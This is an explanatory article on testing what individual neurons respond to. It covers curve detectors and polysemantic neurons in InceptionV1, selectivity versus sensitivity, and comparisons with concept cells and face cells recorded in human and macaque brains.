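# Testing what a neuron responds to by showing it large numbers of inputs

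## Neurons, activations and names guessed from a few examples

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, the weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the program does its task well, and nobody decides in advance what the intermediate parts of the network should do. Interpretability researchers try to work out afterwards what those parts do. A common way to start is to pick a single unit, called a neuron, look at a handful of inputs it responds to strongly, and give it a name such as "curve detector" or "dog head detector".

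A name guessed from a few examples is a hypothesis about how the neuron responds to every possible input, based on perhaps twenty. To test it, researchers run far more inputs through the network and check whether the neuron's responses match the name. Physiologists who record from single cells in the brain's visual areas worked out much of this method decades before anyone applied it to software.

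### What a neuron computes

A neuron receives numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the products, usually together with a constant. The total is the neuron's pre-activation. A second rule, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, then replaces any negative total with zero and leaves positive totals alone. The result is the neuron's activation. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a small case in which the previous layer supplies the numbers 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the neuron's weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01:

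(0.34 × 0.2) + (−0.02 × 0.4) + (1.01 × 0.6) = 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666

The total is positive, so the activation is also 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer receives the same three numbers but has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its pre-activation is −3.018, so its activation is 0. Someone who reads only activations cannot tell this neuron from one whose pre-activation is just below zero, so some researchers record pre-activations too.

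Nothing in this arithmetic refers to curves or dogs. If the neuron has a meaning, that meaning depends on which inputs give large numbers and which do not.

Networks that process images usually apply the same weights at every position on a grid laid over the image, so one set of weights produces a whole map of activations, called a channel. Feucht and Bau point out that some researchers use "neuron" for the entire channel and others for a single position within it. The narrower usage is more convenient for testing because it pairs one input with one number. Under this usage, a neuron is one channel read at one position, and its input is the patch of the image that can affect that position.

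### InceptionV1

Researchers have examined this question most closely in InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a network for classifying photographs that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Going deeper with convolutions*. They trained it on about 1.2 million ImageNet images, each with one of 1,000 labels, many of them as fine as the difference between a Siberian husky and an Eskimo dog. A combination of seven versions won the 2014 ImageNet classification contest, with the correct label missing from its five highest-ranked labels for 6.67% of the test images. The network is small and old by present standards, but researchers still use it, largely because they already know so much about it. For example, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, tried out a new method on its curve detectors because they wanted a case with a known answer.

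InceptionV1 takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through 22 layers with weights. The first few are ordinary convolutional layers. Nine modules follow them, labelled 3a, 3b, 4a to 4e, 5a and 5b. Each module runs filters of several sizes in parallel and stacks the results. The output of 3b is a grid of 28 by 28 positions with 480 channels, so every photograph produces 784 activations in each channel of that layer. The neuron 3b:379 belongs to channel 379 of layer 3b.

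It is usually called a "curve detector", or more exactly a detector of curves in one particular orientation. This is surprising because none of the 1,000 labels is "curve", and the network was trained only to choose the right label. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue that the typical neuron, or failing that some combination of neurons, has an understandable meaning, but they acknowledge that many researchers are deeply sceptical and regard earlier reports of such neurons as mistakes. Curve detectors make a good test case because they fall between edge detectors, which almost everyone accepts, and detectors of ears or faces, which remain contentious.

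### Where the name comes from

The simplest source of a name for a neuron is its top-activating examples. A researcher runs a dataset through the network, records the neuron's activation for each image and looks at the few images with the highest activations. For the curve detectors in 3b, Olah and colleagues found that the top ImageNet images reliably contain a curve in the expected orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. Neighbouring detectors respond to the same shape at other angles. Most people who saw the images would suggest the name "curve" within seconds.

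Feature visualisation supplies the other common kind of evidence. Here the researcher has a computer construct an image that activates the neuron as strongly as possible. Feucht and Bau trace the idea to Dumitru Erhan, who in 2009 proposed searching for the input x* that gives the highest value of a neuron's response h(x) among all inputs of a fixed overall size ρ:

x* = argmax h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

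The search is possible because calculus gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the activation. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start from random noise and repeatedly nudge all the pixels in the direction that raises the activation. Without further constraints, this produces fine, high-frequency patterns that activate the neuron strongly but resemble nothing in a photograph. One remedy is to penalise such patterns. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly between steps, so that only shapes that still activate the neuron after these changes can build up.

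Photographs and optimised images can mislead in different ways, so it helps to use both. A photograph contains much besides whatever raised the activation, whereas the optimiser adds things to its image because they raise it. In one comparison in *Feature Visualization*, the top photographs for a neuron in layer 4a suggest baseballs, while the optimised image suggests stripes. In another, the choice is between clouds and fluffiness. But a single optimised image can show too little of what a neuron responds to. For channel 143 of layer 4a, the first image showed eyes and downward curves, and a reasonable observer might have called the channel a detector of the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then used the optimiser to produce several images that differed from one another. Some had no eyes, and one had upward curves. Fur texture now looked like the better name, and it broadly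 fitted the photographs, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

### Neurons with more than one meaning

Some neurons have no single good name because they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. The standard example of these polysemantic neurons is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to the faces of cats, the fronts of cars and the legs of cats. Olah and colleagues rule out a subtle common property, because feature visualisation produces separate, recognisable images of eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They suggest that such mixtures let a network fit more features into a limited number of neurons, which they call superposition. They observed this happening in one place, where layer 4c has a fairly clean car neuron and the next layer spreads its signal across several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent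 Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) still describes most neurons in today's large models as hard to interpret, but it also reports a minority that recur across separately trained models and become cleaner as models grow.

One answer to polysemantic neurons is to look for better units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe a layer's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large stock. If x is the list of activations at one position, the description has the form x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a fixed direction (a recipe that mixes the layer's neurons in set proportions), and fᵢ(x) measures how much of that direction the input contains. A penalty during training keeps most of the fᵢ at zero for any given input. Each direction is called a sparse autoencoder feature. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors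 of InceptionV1*, applied the technique to the network's early layers and found curve features at orientations where no curve neuron existed. The neuron 3b:359, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, split mainly into one feature for each curve and a third that still responded to both, though the third weakened as Gorton raised the penalty. Fel and colleagues treat both the neurons and these features as slices of one continuous structure that covers every orientation. Whichever unit is best, a sparse autoencoder feature gives one number per input, as a neuron does, and people name it from its top examples, so its name needs the same test.

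### Why the guess needs a test

Top-activating examples are a tiny fraction of the inputs a neuron receives. With 1.2 million training images and 784 positions in each, channel 3b:379 produces about 940 million activations over the training set. Roughly 11% of them, or about a hundred million, are above zero. The twenty strongest are also the least typical of these, and a neuron that responds most strongly to clean curves could respond moderately to something else entirely.

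More than one name can fit the same examples. Many of the images that activate neuron 3b:379 most strongly show clocks. Clocks usually have round rims, so "clock" and "curve" both fit these images, and looking at them more closely won't show which is right. Tracing which parts of the images raised the activation settled the question in favour of "curve". Testing an image that fits only one name, such as the rim of a plate or a clock with a square face, can also separate them.

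In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a case where it was easy to choose the wrong name. They drew two names for neuron 162 of ResNet-18, another image classifier, from the same set of high-activation images: "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". They then used an image generator to make new pictures from each name. The pictures of curly coats activated the neuron 98% of the time, and the pictures of beards 26% of the time. They also ran this check on names from six earlier automatic methods, using a larger network, ResNet-50. On average, the pictures activated the neurons only 45% to 58% of the time, depending on the method.

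The new images matter because the images that suggested a name cannot also confirm it. A name chosen because it fits twenty images will fit those twenty whether or not it is true of the neuron. Suppose an observer has 1,000 possible descriptions in mind, each of which applies to half of all images and has nothing to do with the neuron. By chance, about 31 of them (1,000 divided by 2⁵) will fit all the images in any set of five, and each would seem to describe the neuron. Five new images would eliminate about 30 of those 31.

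More top examples help for the same reason. Dravid and colleagues showed the language model GPT-5.4 the top images for individual vision neurons and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. As they increased the number of images from 2 to 50, fewer neurons appeared to have a single meaning. More examples make coincidences less likely, but they don't separate features that regularly occur together. Clocks and curves go together throughout ImageNet, so a new batch of top examples from it would contain more clocks. The probing dataset, the set of inputs on which researchers test a name, therefore needs new inputs of different kinds, including some that produce weak responses, some that produce none, and some for which the rival names predict different responses.

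### Selectivity and sensitivity

Any such test sorts inputs by whether the named feature is present and whether the neuron is active. This gives four possible outcomes for the name "curve", which here means a curve in the named orientation.

| | Neuron active | Neuron not active |
|---|---|---|
| **Curve present** | Agrees with the name | Counts against sensitivity: a curve that the neuron missed |
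| **Curve absent** | Counts against selectivity: a response to something else | Agrees with the name |

Selectivity, which comes from the left-hand column, is the share of inputs activating the neuron that show the named feature. Sensitivity, which comes from the top row, is the share of inputs showing the feature that activate the neuron. A neuron can score well on one and badly on the other, and a researcher can use the difference to see how the name is wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives an example of each error. If a neuron responds only to dogs and its name is "animals", the name is too broad. Every input that activates the neuron shows an animal, so selectivity is perfect, but sensitivity is poor because cats and horses leave it inactive. If a neuron responds to all cats and its name is "black cat", the name is too narrow. Sensitivity is perfect, but selectivity is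 poor because tabbies activate the neuron too.

Top-activating examples come only from the most extreme end of the left-hand column. They never include a curve that leaves the neuron inactive, so a person can't learn anything about sensitivity from them, however many they inspect. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) makes this objection to a common way of grading names, in which paid raters see a neuron's top inputs and judge how well the description matches. The raters don't see weaker activations, or inputs that fit the description but don't activate the neuron.

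*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a direct test of features from language models. For each feature, the researchers collected 15 passages that activated it, asked a language model to write similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. Some features whose top examples had an obvious common theme scored low, because many of the new passages had the theme but didn't activate the feature.

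## Testing single cells in the brain, and what an artificial network makes easier

Physiologists name cells in the visual system much as interpretability researchers name neurons, and the names depend just as heavily on which inputs were tried. Cells in the primary visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles. Several stages later, in the inferotemporal cortex, some cells respond strongly to faces, and physiologists call them face cells. The medial temporal lobe comes later still. It supports memory and includes the hippocampus and the amygdala, and a few of its cells respond to pictures of one particular person. Recording time is short, so physiologists base each of these names on a list of pictures chosen before the experiment.

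### Recording from one cell

Researchers can rarely record from single cells in people, but epilepsy surgery sometimes makes it possible. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how these experiments work. Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy. In some of these patients, surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain for a few days to a couple of weeks to find out where the seizures start. The researchers thread a bundle of fine wires, each 0.04 millimetres across, through the hollow core of each electrode. The wires extend a few millimetres beyond its tip and pick up the electrical pulses, or spikes, of nearby cells. Surgeons choose the sites on medical grounds, so the researchers have little say in which cells they record.

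The patient then looks at about 100 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals, relatives and friends on a laptop. Each picture appears six times, for one second each time, in shuffled order. After each one the patient presses a key to report whether it showed a person, which keeps them paying attention. The session lasts about half an hour. The researchers choose a new set of pictures for each patient, because things that matter to the patient are more likely to excite these cells.

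A wire usually picks up several cells at once, along with background noise. To separate them, researchers filter the signal, mark every pulse, or spike, that rises above a threshold, and group the spikes by shape, a procedure called spike sorting. In an example from Rey and colleagues, one wire recorded 17,439 spikes in 16 minutes. One group, with 4% of the spikes, responded to a picture of Vladimir Putin. Another, with 1%, responded to the Taj Mahal, and nobody could have seen that response in the unsorted signal.

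After sorting, the researchers count a cell's spikes in a fixed window after each picture appears and compare the count with the baseline, the cell's firing before the picture. Rey and colleagues require the median count between 200 and 600 milliseconds after the picture appears to be more than one spike and at least four standard deviations above the baseline. The firing rate must also stay high for at least 100 milliseconds, and the increase must be consistent across showings. The picture that excites the cell most is its preferred stimulus. In a second session, the researchers show it again, often with variations such as other photographs of the same person or the person's written name.

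Each picture has to be shown several times because a cell responds a little differently each time, but showing 100 pictures six times takes as long as showing 600 pictures once. Repetition also weakens the response. When Rey and colleagues showed pictures 25 to 35 times, the responses declined over roughly the first 15 showings, then levelled off above the baseline. Repeating pictures in a later session is useful only if the wire still picks up the same cell. When Rey and colleagues made a second recording, five hours later, of a cell that had responded to the Taj Mahal, they described it only as "putatively" the same cell.

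### Cells that fire to one celebrity

The most famous cell from these experiments fired in response to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 pictures of other people, animals and places. Some cells of this type, which researchers call concept cells, also fire in response to a person's written or spoken name, so a visual detail shared by the photographs can't explain their responses. *The Value of Failure in Science* recounts that science writers soon linked concept cells to the old idea of a "grandmother cell", a single cell that responds to only one person or thing. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, who reported the Aniston cell with colleagues in 2005, did not accept this interpretation.

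The Aniston cell was perfectly selective among the pictures shown, but 80 other pictures are a very small sample of everything a person can recognise. Some concept cells have been found to respond to more than one subject. Rey and colleagues mention responses to both Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, who starred together in *Friends*, to both the Eiffel Tower and the Tower of Pisa, and to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda.

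Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, used probability to estimate how many untested things such a cell might respond to. Let *a* be the share of all the things a person can recognise that excite a given cell, a quantity they call its sparseness. Suppose a researcher shows S different pictures and the cell responds to s of them. If every value of *a* between 0 and 1 was equally plausible beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability density of *a* after the experiment:

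f(a | s) = (S + 1) × C(S, s) × aˢ × (1 − a)ˢ⁻ˢ′, where the last exponent is the number of pictures that produced no response, S minus s

Here C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures from S. If a cell responds to one of 100 pictures shown, the curve peaks at 1% and has a mean of about 2%. For someone who recognises 20,000 things, 1% is 200 of them.

If a cell responds to 100 of those 20,000 things, or 0.5%, and researchers show it 100 pictures chosen at random, it has a 61% chance of responding to none of them, a 30% chance of responding to exactly one and a 9% chance of responding to two or more. If they recorded many such cells and looked only at those that responded, about three-quarters would seem to respond to a single thing.

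A curve from one cell is too wide to be of much use, and an average over responsive cells would leave out the silent ones. Waydo and colleagues therefore analysed whole sessions, including the cells that responded to nothing. They had 1,425 units (groups of spikes that probably each came from one cell) from 34 sessions with 11 patients. A typical session had 42 units and 88 pictures. When they counted only responses at least five standard deviations above the baseline, the mean estimate of *a* was 0.54%. With a threshold of three standard deviations, it was 1.2%. They concluded that the true value most likely lay between 0.2% and 1%. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, then at 0.54% each cell would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them, and a typical picture would activate about five million of the region's billion or so cells.

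The calculation assumes that all cells have the same sparseness, which looks doubtful even in the original data. With a sparseness of 0.54%, about 16 units in a typical session should respond to at least one picture. On average only about 8 did, yet together they responded to nearly as many pictures as the model predicted. This pattern would also appear if a few cells responded to many pictures and most to almost none, though Waydo and colleagues considered the overall agreement very good.

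Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, tested this possibility on a later set of recordings. A model in which all cells respond to the same share of stimuli fitted very badly. For the hippocampus, a model with two groups fitted well, with 7% of cells responding to 2.6% of stimuli and the other 93% responding to only 0.1%. With the same range of 10,000 to 30,000 objects, most cells would respond to between 10 and 30 things and the rest to between 260 and 780. The less selective cells are much easier to find. In a set of 100 pictures, a less selective cell has a 93% chance of responding at least once, compared with less than 10% for a more selective one, so the 7% would supply about two-fifths of all the cells that respond. Magyar and Collins estimate that researchers would need thousands of different stimuli to measure a rate of 0.1% directly in one cell.

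There are other reasons to think that 50 to 150 is too high. Patients see familiar people and places, which excite more cells than a random selection would. Electrodes also miss cells that stay silent throughout a session. Waydo and colleagues note that as many as 120 to 140 cells can lie within range of a four-wire electrode in part of the hippocampus, but researchers usually identify only one to five of them. If these cells signal that something is familiar or recent, the relevant total might be the few hundred things that the memory system is currently tracking, and a cell might respond to just one or a few of them. The exact number is uncertain, but if a cell responds to only one celebrity in 100 pictures, that is poor evidence that it responds to nobody else.

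The calculation estimates how many things a cell responds to, but not what they have in common. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus*, using 500 photographs of 50 celebrities, ten of each. They recorded from 12 patients and analysed 1,577 cells that fired often enough. Of these, 155 responded selectively to particular people, 53 of them to one celebrity and 102 to several, usually two or three.

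Cao and colleagues then asked whether the celebrities who excited the same cell looked alike. They ran the photographs through an artificial network trained to recognise faces and used its activations to place them on a flat map, with similar faces close together. For each cell, they looked for regions of the map where it fired more than expected by chance, which they estimated by randomly shuffling its responses 1,000 times. For 42 of the 102 cells, all the celebrities that excited the cell fell in a single region, where the faces had similar skin tone, eye shape or lips. Naming such a cell after a list of celebrities would be misleading, since it responds to a certain look. The regions also predicted how cells of this type would respond to new faces.

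The other 60 cells did not fit this description, so the finding doesn't replace the concept-cell explanation in general. Appearance and association are also hard to separate. Cao and colleagues compared both explanations for 62 cells that responded to several people, and found that 16 followed only appearance, 6 followed only associations between the people, 21 followed both, and 19 followed neither. The 21 cells are ambiguous in the same way as neuron 3b:379 was with the clock photographs, because the available examples fit two descriptions equally well.

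### What counts as a face cell

Researchers have much more control in experiments on macaques. They can use functional MRI, which measures blood flow, to locate clusters of face cells, called face patches, and then put electrodes into them. Tsao, Freiwald and colleagues (2006) made a strong claim about one such patch in the title of their paper, *A Cortical Region Consisting Entirely of Face-Selective Cells*.

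Whether a cell is called a face cell usually depends on a comparison of averages. If its mean firing rate above background is r_f for faces and r_n for other objects, a common index is (r_f − r_n) / (r_f + r_n). A value of 0.5 means that the cell responds three times as strongly to faces. Because the index compares two average responses, and the second depends on which objects were included, it is not the same as selectivity. For one cell that scored very highly, the comparison used 30 faces and 22 objects.

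Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020), in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, found a weakness in the usual practice of testing cells with pictures of one object at a time. They implanted arrays of 32 electrodes in two macaques. When they showed isolated objects, cells in the middle face patch of both animals responded strongly to faces and weakly to bodies. They then showed large natural scenes. While the monkey looked at a fixed spot, they moved each scene so that different parts of it fell within the small area of the visual field that excited the cells. This let them map the responses to each scene.

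The strongest responses came from faces, as expected, but the cells also responded when a mask, a basket or a paper bag completely covered the face. To find out whether the body underneath was responsible, Arcaro and colleagues edited scenes so that the same object appeared twice, once on top of a body and once somewhere else. The response was stronger when the object was on top of the body, across 8 scenes for one monkey and 15 for the other. A body made no difference to the response to a real face. With headless bodies at various angles, the cells responded most when the missing head would have fallen within their area, although feet also had some effect. The cells' preference is therefore better described as a place where a face ought to be than as a face. Arcaro and colleagues pooled 28 to 32 recording sites in each array, so the results mostly describe groups of cells, but the effect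 also appeared at individual sites.

In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) used the cells' responses to determine the pictures. Their program, XDream, generates images with an artificial network, shows them to the monkey and uses the recorded firing rates to produce the next set of images. They analysed 39 images evolved for face cells and 47 evolved for other cells. The images evolved for face cells excited those cells about as strongly as photographs of faces did. One cell fired at 26 spikes per second above background for human faces and 64 for its evolved images.

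They then asked people what they saw. In one of six experiments, people judged whether an image contained a face. They answered "yes" 94% of the time for photographs of faces, 19% for images evolved for face cells, 11% for images evolved for other cells and 5% for photographs of other objects. The image generator can't produce realistic photographs, which might have made any face hard to recognise, so Bardon and colleagues also used it to imitate real photographs of faces. People still answered "yes" to these 84% of the time. Bardon and colleagues concluded that the cells respond to visual features that are common in faces, whether or not those features together form a face. The obvious weakness is that the cells belonged to monkeys and the judgements came from people, and a monkey might see a face where a person does not.

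Two other experiments also suggest that face cells respond more to parts than to whole faces. In *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* (2022), researchers swapped the eyes, mouth, head and body between pictures of different macaques. The cells mostly responded to particular parts and were not very sensitive to how the parts were combined. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024) used 100 pictures of objects in which people see an illusory face, each matched with a picture of the same sort of object without one. Some recording sites responded more to the illusory faces, but the objects' parts explained the responses better than their face-like arrangement did.

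These results are hard to reconcile with the responses to covered faces. A paper bag has no eyes or mouth, so the response to it can't depend on facial parts alone. "Visual features" might include a body in the right position, but then the description is too broad to rule out much.

Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, studied the weaker responses, whose differences are lost when an index averages them. They recorded responses in and around macaque face patches to hundreds of objects that were not faces. The responses were graded, and a cell's pattern of responses to these objects predicted how strongly it favoured faces. Colour and simple measures of shape did not explain the pattern, but features from artificial networks trained to recognise objects in general did, and they explained it better than features from networks trained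 on faces. Vinken and colleagues concluded that a face cell is best described by a direction in a general space of objects, where faces lie far along that direction and other objects also have positions on it.

Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, tested this conclusion directly. They recorded from three macaques, and their main set of pictures contained 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. They converted each picture into 60 numbers using AlexNet, an artificial network that classifies images. For each cell, they found the direction in this 60-dimensional space along which its firing rate increased most, once for faces and once for other objects. If a single direction describes the cell, the two results should agree.

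When Shi and colleagues averaged the responses over most of the period after a picture appeared, the direction for objects explained none of the differences in a cell's response to faces, and vice versa. They found the reason by dividing the response into 20-millisecond windows. For roughly the first 100 milliseconds, the two directions agreed, and both pointed towards faces. Then the direction for faces changed abruptly, while the direction for objects stayed the same. In the middle face patch, 62% of cells reversed along the two main dimensions, so that a change in a face that had increased the response now reduced it. The cells also began to respond to finer differences between faces. Shi and colleagues could reconstruct faces from the cells' activity in either period, and the later period gave better results when they used many cells. However, a method fitted to one period failed completely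 on the other.

Shi and colleagues argue that the cells first detect a face and then help tell faces apart. Shahab Bakhtiari, a psychologist not involved in the work, told The Transmitter that the rival theories had described the same cells at different moments (*Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate*, 2026). Johannes Fahrenfort, another outside psychologist, accepted that the cells switch but doubted this interpretation. He said the switch might instead reflect a change in how the animal organises or consciously experiences the picture.

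The switch explains part of the conflict with Vinken and colleagues. Both groups found that a cell's responses to ordinary objects show how it separates faces from everything else. Vinken and colleagues reported that these responses also gave information, beyond what faces provided, about how the cell separates one face from another, but Shi and colleagues found that the directions for objects did not predict responses among faces. The newer study, by Shi and colleagues, has stronger evidence on this point because it followed the response over time and the earlier study did not.

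The timing of the response also helps interpret the results for covered faces. Shi and colleagues found that animal bodies with no visible face sometimes produced a higher average firing rate than real faces but never caused the switch, while some degraded faces produced weak responses and did cause it. A researcher who records only the average firing rate would therefore rank some bodies above some faces, even though the cell's response to them develops differently. Testing whether "face" is the right label for these cells requires choosing a time window as well as pictures.

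### What is easier in an artificial network

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, the first author of *Zoom In*, listed ways artificial networks are easier to study than brains. Olah claims no real knowledge of neuroscience, but the recordings described above mostly support the list.

For testing a neuron's name, the most important advantage of an artificial network is that a researcher can record every neuron on as many inputs as they like. Shi and colleagues showed most pictures about ten times and a smaller test set about thirty times, at a rate of one every 300 milliseconds. This made about 33,000 showings, or nearly three hours without breaks. Showing a macaque all 1.2 million ImageNet training images ten times each at that rate would take six weeks of continuous viewing. A computer can run them through InceptionV1 once and record all the neurons at the same time.

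Each image needs to be shown only once because the network has no recording noise or fatigue. Running the same image again gives the same activation, apart from tiny rounding differences, so a researcher can use every run for a new image. Earlier images also don't affect the responses to later ones, unlike the repeated pictures in the human experiments. InceptionV1 produces one number for each neuron and patch, a convenience Olah doesn't list, so there is no time window to choose and no equivalent of the switch in face cells. Sampling still leaves some uncertainty, because a different set of photographs would give a somewhat different figure for selectivity.

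Shared weights reduce the number of names to test. Olah compares about 150 million cells in the human primary visual cortex with about 1,000 distinct neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1. Sharing also lets a researcher test the name of channel 3b:379 in 784 places on one photograph. Neighbouring patches overlap and come from the same scene, so these tests are not independent, and a researcher learns much more from a thousand different photographs than from a thousand patches of one or two.

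Every laboratory can also study the same network. In the standard copy of InceptionV1, neuron 4c:447 is a car detector, and anyone who doubts this can test the same neuron with other images. Physiologists usually can't do this because they lose access to a cell within days or weeks. Even after five hours, Rey and colleagues couldn't be certain they had found the same cell. However, testing the artificial neuron confirms what it detects in only one trained copy, and most neurons have no close counterpart in a network trained again from scratch.

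Olah also counts feature visualisation as an advantage, because if the optimised image shows a whole dog's head, the neuron is probably not responding to an ear alone. Olah cautions that the constraints that make such images readable also affect what they show. At the time, Olah doubted that neuroscientists could do the same, because their methods optimised images for an artificial network that stood in for the brain. XDream largely avoids this objection by using the cell's own responses. It is still slower and less exact than following the gradient in an artificial network, but the difference is smaller than the essay suggests. For testing a name, an optimised image is useful as a counterexample or a source of new ideas, but like top-activating examples, it can't measure sensitivity.

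Because an artificial network's weights are known, a researcher can gather evidence about a neuron without showing it any inputs. For example, they can look at how a neuron in 3b combines the neurons before it and check whether that combination would detect a curve. This is a valuable additional check on the neuron's name, but it relies on the names given to the earlier neurons, which are also hypotheses.

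In an artificial network, researchers can set a neuron to exactly zero, force it to a chosen value or change individual weights, then see how the network's output changes. Olah mentions work in which researchers removed trees and windows from generated pictures by switching off particular neurons, and work in which they made a game-playing agent blind to one type of enemy. Such experiments show what the rest of the network does with a neuron's activation, rather than what activates the neuron. A neuron could respond only to curves, and so be correctly called a curve detector, yet have almost no effect on the final label.

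### Trying physiologists' methods on artificial networks

These advantages also make artificial networks useful for checking the methods. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that neuroscientists know too little about whether their standard analyses lead to correct explanations. A mathematically sound analysis can still produce an appealing account that is wrong. Lindsay proposes applying the same analyses to artificial networks, using the results to form a hypothesis, and testing it with further experiments on the network. If the hypothesis's predictions fail, the analysis has produced a plausible but inaccurate explanation.

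For this purpose, the network only has to meet the assumptions of the method and doesn't need to work like a brain. AlexNet can take the shapes that physiologists drew for visual area V4, for instance, without any changes. Shi and colleagues used AlexNet for a similar check on their own analysis. They worried that the two directions might disagree because predictions from objects don't extend well to faces. So they applied the analysis to artificial neurons that have a single direction by construction, and correctly found that the two directions were related.

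Lindsay sees an advantage in testing methods on artificial networks that nobody yet understands. Methods are often tested on artificial data with a known answer, but a researcher who knows the answer may steer the analysis towards it without noticing. Also, when a result in the brain makes no sense, a neuroscientist can blame input from a region they didn't record or a change in the animal's state. With an artificial network they have all the data, so a failure to explain it suggests that the method is flawed or that no simple explanation exists.

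Single-cell selectivity has done poorly as a method in such tests. Lindsay cites several studies in which how selectively individual neurons responded had little to do with how well a network performed its task, and in some cases the relationship was negative. A researcher therefore can't take a selective response as a sign that a neuron is important, even if the neuron's name correctly describes what it responds to.

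### Someone still has to choose the inputs

Even with a perfect recording and a correct analysis, a researcher still has to choose which inputs to try, and more inputs of the usual sort may not help. The face cells that Arcaro and colleagues studied responded weakly to isolated bodies. A million more photographs of isolated bodies would probably have produced the same result, and none would have shown a body with a paper bag where the head should be. ImageNet is much more varied than a physiologist's set of pictures, but it is still limited to photographs that fit its labels.

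Olah points out that researchers don't know every function a neuron might have, so they can't list all the candidates and design an image to distinguish them. Someone who has thought only of "face" and "body" has no reason to test a bag on top of a body. Optimised images can suggest possibilities that nobody had considered, as the evolved pictures did for face cells. A large collection of photographs can too, because it contains objects that nobody chose with the neuron in mind, like the spoon that activated a dog-fur detector.

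## Natural images from the whole range of activation

In 2020 a team at OpenAI studied the ten curve detectors in layer 3b of InceptionV1 to persuade sceptics that at least one kind of meaningful neuron exists. Half of the study uses photographs from ImageNet, and the other half uses curves that the researchers drew.

### Four claims in one name

It is fairly easy to show that when a curve detector fires strongly (has a high activation), the image contains a curve. The team thought people who argue about the name "curve detector" are often arguing about other things, and they separated four claims a sceptic might dispute.

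Causality is the claim that the curve itself excites the neuron, rather than something that tends to appear alongside curves, such as a clock face. It implies nothing about how the neuron affects the network's final answer. Generality is the claim that the neuron responds to many sorts of curves, over a wide range of radii and whatever their colour, brightness or texture. Purity is the claim that the neuron has no other function. An edge or an angle may excite it a little, but the team regard this as a natural result of the way the network detects curves. Family is the claim that the curve neurons together cover every orientation.

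Photographs are mainly useful for testing causality and purity. The team relied more on drawn curves to test generality, because they could change one property of a drawing without changing the others.

Later work has qualified the family claim more than the others. The team rotated photographs and recorded how each neuron's activation changed. As one neuron's response faded, a neighbour's rose, and together they seemed to cover the full circle. A finer plot, made with drawn curves, had two large gaps and some smaller ones. The team thought neurons that respond to curves in two orientations partly filled these gaps, and Gorton later found curve features that filled several of them. Fel and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the OpenAI study, argued for a single continuous structure. They used units that describe each input with up to 16 numbers instead of one, and found that one such unit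 stayed active at every orientation.

### From strong firing to silence

Feature visualisation had already given the team some evidence for purity. Even when they set the optimiser to produce images that differed from one another, every image showed curves. For a polysemantic neuron like 4e:55, the same method would probably have produced both cats and cars. But optimised images show only what activates a neuron most, so the team also looked at how one neuron, 3b:379, responds across ImageNet. They studied only one because part of the work had to be done by hand, but they expected the main results to hold for the other nine.

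They started with the distribution of the neuron's pre-activations. The mean is about −200, and only 11% of the values are above zero. So a typical patch of a photograph pushes the neuron well below its firing threshold.

Above zero, the activations follow an exponential distribution, so each fixed increase in activation divides the number of inputs that reach it by the same factor. If one firing in ten exceeded 200, for example, one in a hundred would exceed 400 and one in a thousand would exceed 600. The distribution forms a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis. It has no second peak at the high end where "real" curves collect, so it provides no natural threshold between a response and a non-response.

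Next, the team drew images at random from each level of pre-activation and laid them out in order. The change from one end to the other was gradual:

| Pre-activation | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the neuron's feature visualisation |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves: too flat, slightly rotated or with some other defect |
| Near zero | Straight lines or images with no arcs, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
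| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation |

The bottom row, which we wouldn't see if we looked only at activations, supports the part of the name that mentions orientation. A curve at the wrong angle inhibits 3b:379 more than an image with no curve does.

Photographs can also correct a name based on simpler images. With simpler images, the neuron 4a:406, one layer further on, seems to detect upward-facing curves, but it also has puzzling responses at two other angles. The photographs that excite it show the tops of cups and pans seen from the side. The team concluded that it is better described as detecting tilted circles in three dimensions, and used it as an example of how subjective naming can be.

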